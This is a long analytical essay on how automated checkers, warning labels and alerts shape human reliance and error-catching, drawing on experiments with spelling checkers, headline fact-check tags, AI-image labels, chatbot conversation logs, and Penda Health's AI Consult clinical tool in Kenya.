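As before, d is the share of errors that the checker flags. Users catch a share h of the flagged errors and a share v of the unflagged ones, and without the tool they would catch a share u of all errors. If they stop checking unflagged answers, v is zero, and they catch more errors with the tool than without it only if d is greater than u ÷ h, which is 62.5% in this example.

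| Errors the checker flags | Errors that get through if users stop checking the rest | Errors that get through if users still catch half of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | 60 | 35 |
| 70 of 100 | 44 | 29 |
| 90 of 100 | 28 | 23 |

Users can check less carefully than before and still do better than they would without a tool. Even with the weakest checker in the table, this holds if they catch more than one in five of the errors it doesn't flag.

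Careful readers have the most to lose from relying on a checker. Someone who would catch 60 of the 100 errors unaided misses 40, but misses 44 when relying on the checker that flags 70. With the same checker and habits, someone who would catch only 20 unaided goes from missing 80 errors to missing 44.

It can still be reasonable to stop after checking the flagged answers. With the checker that flags 70 errors, users who also checked all 840 unflagged answers would catch 15 more errors, or one for every 56 answers checked. Among the flagged answers, they catch about one error for every three they check. The extra work would be worthwhile for a drug dose but might not be for a casual email.

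The condition also doesn't account for right answers that the checker wrongly flags. The checker that flags 70 errors prevents six mistakes overall, but it also flags 90 right answers, and users lose this benefit if the false alarms make them reject six of those.

There is little direct evidence on whether people stop checking unflagged AI output. In the car-buying experiment, people who saw flags didn't search less on the easy questions, where the tool rarely marked anything in red. In Do and Geyer's experiment, fewer people opened Wikipedia when the false parts of a biography were highlighted, but the difference could be due to chance. The highlights were also always right, so readers had good reason not to check the unmarked text.

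### What a spelling checker did to careful writers

The clearest example of people overlooking unflagged errors comes from a 2005 experiment with an older tool that checked human writing. In it, 65 students at a US university edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged.

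The researchers divided the students into two groups by their verbal scores on university admission tests. The checker helped both groups with the errors it flagged, and the weaker group caught up with the stronger one.

The checker made both the stronger and the weaker students do worse on the errors it missed, such as "Go ahead with the complete role-out", where "role" should be "roll". The stronger students corrected many more of these errors than the weaker ones when the checker was off, but when it was on they left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker students.

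Both groups also introduced errors into more of the correct passages when the checker was on. For example, the software could lead a writer to change "Multiple regression was run" to "Multiple regressions were run", which is grammatical but means something different.

The software flagged half of the real errors in the letter, the same share as the weakest checker in the table above. The stronger students needed little help with the flagged errors and did worse on the other two kinds of passage. The checker therefore probably made their letters worse overall.

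The researchers deliberately made misses and false alarms as common as correct flags, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm in ordinary writing. The groups were also small, averaging about 16 students for each combination of ability and software setting. The researchers suggest that students trusted the software too much and were glad to avoid the effort of looking for errors themselves, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that people treat a modern AI checker the same way.

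### How warnings affect unmarked text

A warning on one item can change how people judge the items around it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They argue that when some false headlines carry warnings, people may take a missing warning as a sign that fact-checkers have approved the headline, even if nobody has checked it.

In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the ratings of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised those of untagged headlines by 0.011. When the researchers asked some of these participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said someone had checked and verified the headline.

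The effects were larger in the second experiment, in which 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps | Would share, some false headlines stamped |
|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | – | 16.1% |
| False, without stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

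The stamps still reduced the overall sharing of false headlines, because they covered three-quarters of those headlines. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, stamping less than about 32% of false headlines would increase their overall sharing. In practice, the effect on unstamped headlines might shrink as coverage fell, because people would have less reason to assume that someone had checked the unstamped ones.

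Much of the extra trust was reasonable. Half of all the headlines were true, compared with 16 of the 20 without a stamp, so a missing stamp raised the chance that a headline was true from 50% to 80%. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that someone who applies Bayes' rule should find a headline more credible when it has no warning. A clean result from the imaginary checker justifies more trust for the same reason. People make a mistake only if they raise their trust too much, but even a justified increase makes the remaining false items more persuasive.

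A third group saw the "FALSE" stamps and also "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines. For this group, a missing stamp meant that nobody had checked the headline, and only half of the unstamped headlines were true. The implied truth effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

An AI checker could follow this example by marking what passed, what failed and what it didn't check. But some of its passes will be wrong, whereas the stamps in the experiment were always right. Adding a "TRUE" stamp to headlines also raised the proportion of people willing to share them from 40.9% to 46.0%, and a mistaken pass could similarly make a false claim more persuasive.

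Other experiments give mixed support for the effect. In one, putting "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags on some news headlines did not change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment found an effect so small that even a fairly large study could miss it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 participants, on political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI-generated images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

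Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 12 posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts had real photographs and six had AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a control group saw none. The labels made those images seem about 0.27 standard deviations less authentic. They also made unlabelled images seem 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large.

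Most of this increase seems to have been for real photographs, where it was warranted. The effect was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, where the estimate was about half as large. The study was too small to establish that the two effects differed, so it leaves open whether partial labelling makes people more likely to be fooled by AI images that lack a label.

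### Checkers that share the author's blind spots

A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an answer passes two checkers, each as accurate as the imaginary checker. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 10% to 3.6% after the first check and to 1.2% after the second. If they always make the same mistakes, the second check leaves the chance at 3.6%, but seeing another clean result may still make the user more confident.

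The comparison described earlier, from Song's study of AI reviewers, is a case in between. One review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, the two reviews together would have found about 96 errors. They found 85, leaving 65 unnoticed instead of about 54. The reviewers may have shared weaknesses, or some errors may have been hard for any reviewer to find.

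Reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models. On average, two Claude reviews both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song warns that differences in how many errors each model finds can also affect the overlap, so these figures don't prove that the models have different blind spots.

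The study may understate the problem for a model that checks its own work. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions. A model's unintentional mistakes seemed plausible to it when it wrote them, and they may seem plausible again when it checks the text. The miss rate for planted errors could therefore be lower than the rate for unintentional errors, which matter most to users.

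Checkers can also miss the same errors as their users, as they did with the omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment. Expertise may sometimes help. Gordon and colleagues quote a commentator who said that Code Interpreter, a data-analysis feature of ChatGPT, made logical mistakes that "only an expert could have caught".

### Citations as a sign of quality

A citation can make an answer look checked even if nobody has opened the source. Unless the system cites sources more often for true claims than for false ones, a citation's presence is not evidence that a claim is true. If a chatbot puts a link after every sentence, the links don't help users tell true sentences from false ones until they read the linked pages.

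In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on sources and explanations, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Blanchard and colleagues argue that citations make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

However, the sources in that experiment were real and relevant, and most participants never opened one. Those participants could not have noticed if a link had led to an irrelevant page.

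Court cases show that even trained professionals sometimes trust citations without checking them. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over AI-generated filings that cited nonexistent cases or other false authorities. The courts treated these errors as the lawyers' failure to verify, not as excusable mistakes by the tool. Because such cases come to light only when a lawyer has failed to check, they don't show how often that happens.

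Researchers could test whether citations that don't support an answer still raise trust in it by attaching supporting links to some answers and irrelevant links to others, then comparing the reactions of people who don't open the links. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' summary table appears to have done this. Misplaced trust remains a plausible risk, particularly with a checker that puts a link beside the word "supported".

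### When a narrow check looks like a broad one

A clean result covers only what the tool tested:

| Type of check | What a clean result means | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a document | The text agrees with the document | The document may be out of date |
| Web search | The search found similar content | The pages may repeat the same mistake |
| Logical rules | The answer follows from the rules and the stated facts | The user may have stated the facts wrongly |
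| Repeated sampling | The model keeps giving the same answer | The model may be wrong every time |
| Spelling check | Each word exists | It may be the wrong word for the sentence |

Users have broader questions, such as whether they can act on the answer. The mistakes Gordon and colleagues count include faulty reasoning, faulty code, stories that mix up their characters, and summaries that leave out important information. A tool that checks one sentence at a time can't detect these omissions.

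The best evidence that people read too much into a narrow check comes from labels that show whether AI made an image. These labels don't show whether the accompanying claim is true, since a post can illustrate a true story with an AI-generated picture or a false one with a real photograph. In the experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI images made people less likely to believe and share posts even when the claims were true.

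*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that when AI images carried labels, false claims seemed more credible if they appeared with human-made images. People may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, when it only suggested that the image was not AI-generated.

In Lin and Zhang's experiment with 433 people, disclosing that AI had written a science post on social media made correct information seem less credible and false information seem more credible. A general distrust of AI would explain only the first effect.

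More specific wording may not solve the problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested two labels, "AI-generated" and "Misleading", and found that both reduced perceived authenticity by almost exactly the same amount. They suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful. However, the labels were less different than they sound, because the text below each one said that the post contained AI-generated media.

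These labels all describe where content came from. A checker that labels an answer "accurate" after comparing it with only one document could cause more confusion, because the word suggests a broader test.

### When the confidence is justified

Developers can reply that people are right to trust an accurate checker and that refusing to do so would be under-reliance. If a tool flagged 95% of wrong answers and only 2% of right ones, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong would have only about a 0.6% chance if the tool didn't flag it. Users who caught 80% of the flagged errors and checked nothing else would catch 76% of all errors, more than most people would catch without the tool.

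This reply is sound if the developer has measured the checker's accuracy on the kind of answers it will check, and if users understand what it tested. The second condition is hard to meet by explanation alone. In the second headline experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. They also told the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps that an unstamped headline was either true or unchecked. The implied truth effect still appeared. Some extra trust in unstamped headlines was reasonable, and every participant received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation kept participants from trusting those headlines too much.

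Telling people about a system's weak points has worked better. In a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors. This is the closest test of a scope statement, but the descriptions were of the AI that gave the advice, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a similar description of a checker. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a study in which matching a language model's explanations to its actual confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought it was and how accurate it was.

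However, showing a confidence figure beside a wrong verdict didn't prevent over-reliance in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. None of these experiments compared people who knew how many errors a checker misses with people who didn't.

A developer who wants to publish such a figure should report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of error. Users also need to know how often the chatbot is wrong to work out the remaining risk. The bank could spare them the calculation by stating how many unflagged answers about interest rates were wrong in its latest test.

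Removing the clean result isn't a good solution either. Microsoft's 2006 blog post *The Spelling Check is Complete* describes how an Office team removed the message of that name because users could only click "OK". Within hours, users complained that they could no longer tell when the check had finished, and the team restored the message.

That message reported only that the check had finished, not that the text was correct. An AI checker could do the same and add what it had tested. For the interest rate, it might display "Matches the bank's July 2024 rate sheet. Later changes not checked." The customer would then know that the rate might be out of date and could ask the bank for the current one.

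## Warnings and checks in everyday and repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. They can show whether people understand a flag and act on it, but not whether people still read flags after a month, learn from them or stop looking for errors themselves.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day, a tenth of the answers are wrong, and the imaginary checker from the earlier table reviews them all. In 30 days the checker raises 48 flags, 27 of them false alarms, and misses nine wrong answers. A user who finds out that most of the flags were false has a reason to start ignoring them. One who never learns which answers were wrong may keep trusting the checker however bad it is. A one-hour experiment is too short for either to happen.

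The evidence on longer use comes mainly from chatbot conversation records, a tool used in Kenyan clinics, and hospital software that warns doctors about drugs. No separate tool checked the chatbots' answers, and the clinic and hospital tools checked human decisions rather than AI output.

### How people reply to chatbots

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to have recorded. The ShareChat conversations they used were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

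A language model sorted the replies. In about a quarter of the answer-and-reply pairs, the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it. In 71.3% of the other 368,644 pairs, the user accepted the answer, meaning they carried on without visibly questioning it. In the remaining 28.7%, the user checked the answer, for example by asking "What is your source?", or challenged it by disputing it or offering a correction.

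People may be more likely to share a conversation in which they caught a chatbot making a mistake, which would inflate these figures. The rate of checking and challenging was indeed higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%), but the collections also differ in their chatbots and users.

Users often had little to check the answers against. Of the 368,644 answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority with phrases such as "research suggests", while only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because a reviewer checked about 20 of the phrases that the software had counted as appeals to authority and found that only two-thirds qualified. The records may also omit links that users saw on screen. But even if the share of answers appealing to authority is a third lower, they outnumber answers with written links by about 16 to one.

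Users questioned answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, length and model, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher after such answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked such answers slightly more but challenged them less.

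Users also checked and challenged answers more often when the answers suggested checking or included disclaimers. The wording may not have caused this, because a difficult question can make both the chatbot hedge and the user doubt the answer. All the features of the answers together predicted the type of user reply only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, much as checking was concentrated among certain people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. The rate of questioning stayed roughly level throughout the longer conversations, so there is no sign that users tired of it. However, the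 analysis doesn't follow individual users across conversations.

The analysis also misses most checking outside the chat. The records don't include clicks on sources or outside searches, and the analysis leaves out any answer that received no reply. It would therefore miss a customer who doubts an interest rate, closes the chat and phones the bank. The researchers also didn't know which answers were right, so they can't say how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

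The labels are uncertain. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" and 81% of the "accepting". Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

### A checker in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a checker called AI Consult since 2024. It reviews what clinicians write in patients' electronic records, so it checks human decisions rather than AI output. But it shares a practical problem with tools that check AI output, which is getting busy people to read the findings day after day.

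The first version of the tool worked only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians increasingly preferred brief feedback. By September 2024, they chose the one-paragraph summary alone in 58% of the visits where they used the tool, and the detailed version alone in 9%.

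Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians may therefore use it too little, since someone who is sure of a wrong diagnosis sees no reason to ask for a check. The same problem would affect any AI checker that runs only on request.

The second version runs automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews what the clinician has written so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

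- green, a tick, means that the tool has no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, means a moderate concern
- red, a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, means a serious concern

Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, who works at Penda, describes a yellow alert to check the heart of a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose, because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She could do the check herself, so she didn't have to rely on the tool's assessment.

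To test the second version, Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study covered about 39,600 visits, with 57 clinicians in one group and 49 in the other. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

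The table covers the main part of the study, from 1 March. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
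| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers could have received a poor rating. However, incorrect main diagnoses and inappropriate medicines also became less common, which better notes alone are less likely to explain. The physicians agreed only moderately on which visits contained errors.

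The median consultation also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

### When serious alerts went unresolved

At first, the tool made little difference to serious problems. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts.

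Penda then began what it called active deployment. Experienced colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers praised clinicians who used it well. Each clinician also learned how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

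The tool also reduced errors more in the main period than in the first month. It reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% in the main period, and diagnostic errors by 6.4% and 16.0%. Neither first-month reduction was statistically significant.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also repaired the software. In the first month, advice often arrived late and red alerts didn't appear reliably. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine. No group received the repaired software without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

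The clinicians who left the fewest red alerts unresolved went from leaving them in about 20% of visits to leaving none, while those who left the most improved at first and then slipped back towards the end. The main period lasted only seven weeks, and a longer study might have found more backsliding.

An unresolved alert does not necessarily mean the clinician made a mistake. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings. The figures include visits in which the alert stayed hidden.

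| Part of the visit | Error rate, final result red | Error rate, final result yellow | Error rate, final result green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The physicians found no significant error in about a third of the treatments with a final red result, so a clinician would probably have been right to dismiss some of those alerts. A third of the treatments with a green result contained an error. For tests, the colour didn't distinguish good choices from bad ones, yet clinicians saw the same green tick as for a diagnosis.

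### Whether patients benefited

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda called them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

A later randomised trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, looked at patients' health more directly. It involved more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% of patients in each group, with no significant difference. A panel of clinicians who didn't know who had used the tool judged notes and treatment plans to be better with it.

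The trial supports the earlier finding that the alerts change what clinicians write and plan. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit to patients, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### Why people stop reading alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. Doctors often override these alerts, keeping the order despite the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed research on how often this happens, the reasons doctors give and whether the overrides were appropriate. The loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings is usually called "alert fatigue".

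The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are being careless, because overriding a false alarm is the right decision. Suppose a user ignores all 160 flags from the imaginary checker. Ninety of them are false alarms, so 56% of the overrides are appropriate, but the user also misses all 70 errors that the checker found. A high share of appropriate overrides can therefore result from poor alerts, even if users can't tell correct alerts from false ones.

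Records can also overstate how often people follow warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of 20 frequently overridden drug alerts, many doctors who changed an order after an alert later placed the original order again. The researchers therefore counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. An AI checker's log could overstate compliance in the same way if users delete a flagged sentence and later put it back.

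False alarms make alerts less worth reading. If each flag takes two minutes to check, a user of the imaginary checker spends about 4.6 minutes per error found when 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. When only 2% are wrong, the checker raises 112 flags per 1,000 answers, of which only 14 are correct, so finding each error takes an average of 16 minutes. Users therefore have more reason to ignore the checker as the chatbot improves, even if the checker stays equally accurate.

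Longer answers also get more flags. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of correct claims and makes these mistakes independently, 88% of answers made up of 20 correct claims will have at least one flag. Users learn little from a flag if they see one on nearly every long answer.

Early versions of Penda's AI Consult raised too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger a new check and another red alert before the clinician had finished writing. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians could begin to ignore alerts when the tool raised too many. The developers made the tool more lenient about missing history, although a more lenient tool also misses more omissions. They also limited pop-ups to serious concerns, but some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue after the changes.

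The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for AI checkers as for drug alerts in hospitals, but users may override the flags at a different rate than doctors override the alerts. A doctor knows the patient and can often judge an alert immediately, whereas a bank customer who sees a flag on an interest rate usually lacks that kind of knowledge and is less able to tell which flags to ignore. Doctors may also be defending their own decisions, while the customer didn't write the chatbot's answer and may give it up more easily.

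Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI code reviewers' suggestions, the closest figure for AI feedback in everyday work. Like an override rate, this adoption rate doesn't show how carefully people read the suggestions.

### Whether people learn or become dependent

A checker that explains its findings could teach people to avoid errors. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool gave a red alert on its first review of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

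However, AI Consult was used both to give clinicians feedback and to measure their improvement. Clinicians may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off would help separate these explanations, especially if physicians observed the consultations instead of reading the notes.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study that did test people without help, had a less encouraging result. Its 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed their judgments with an AI and then judged new items alone. They did 21% better on average with the AI's help, but by week four their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start.

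The participants may have come to depend on the AI or put in less effort as the weeks went by. The study was also small and concerned news, not AI answers. But it shows why good results with a tool are not evidence that people have learned from it. Both these participants and Penda's clinicians made an attempt before the AI responded, so making people think first may not be enough to prevent dependence.

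No published study appears to follow people for weeks as they use a checker on AI answers. The DeepMind fact-checking research came closest. In that work, showing evidence stopped helping as the pool of workers became more experienced, but the same people weren't followed over time. A study that did this would need to include errors the checker misses and occasionally switch the checker off. Otherwise, a user who had learned to spot errors would look the same as one who simply followed the flags.
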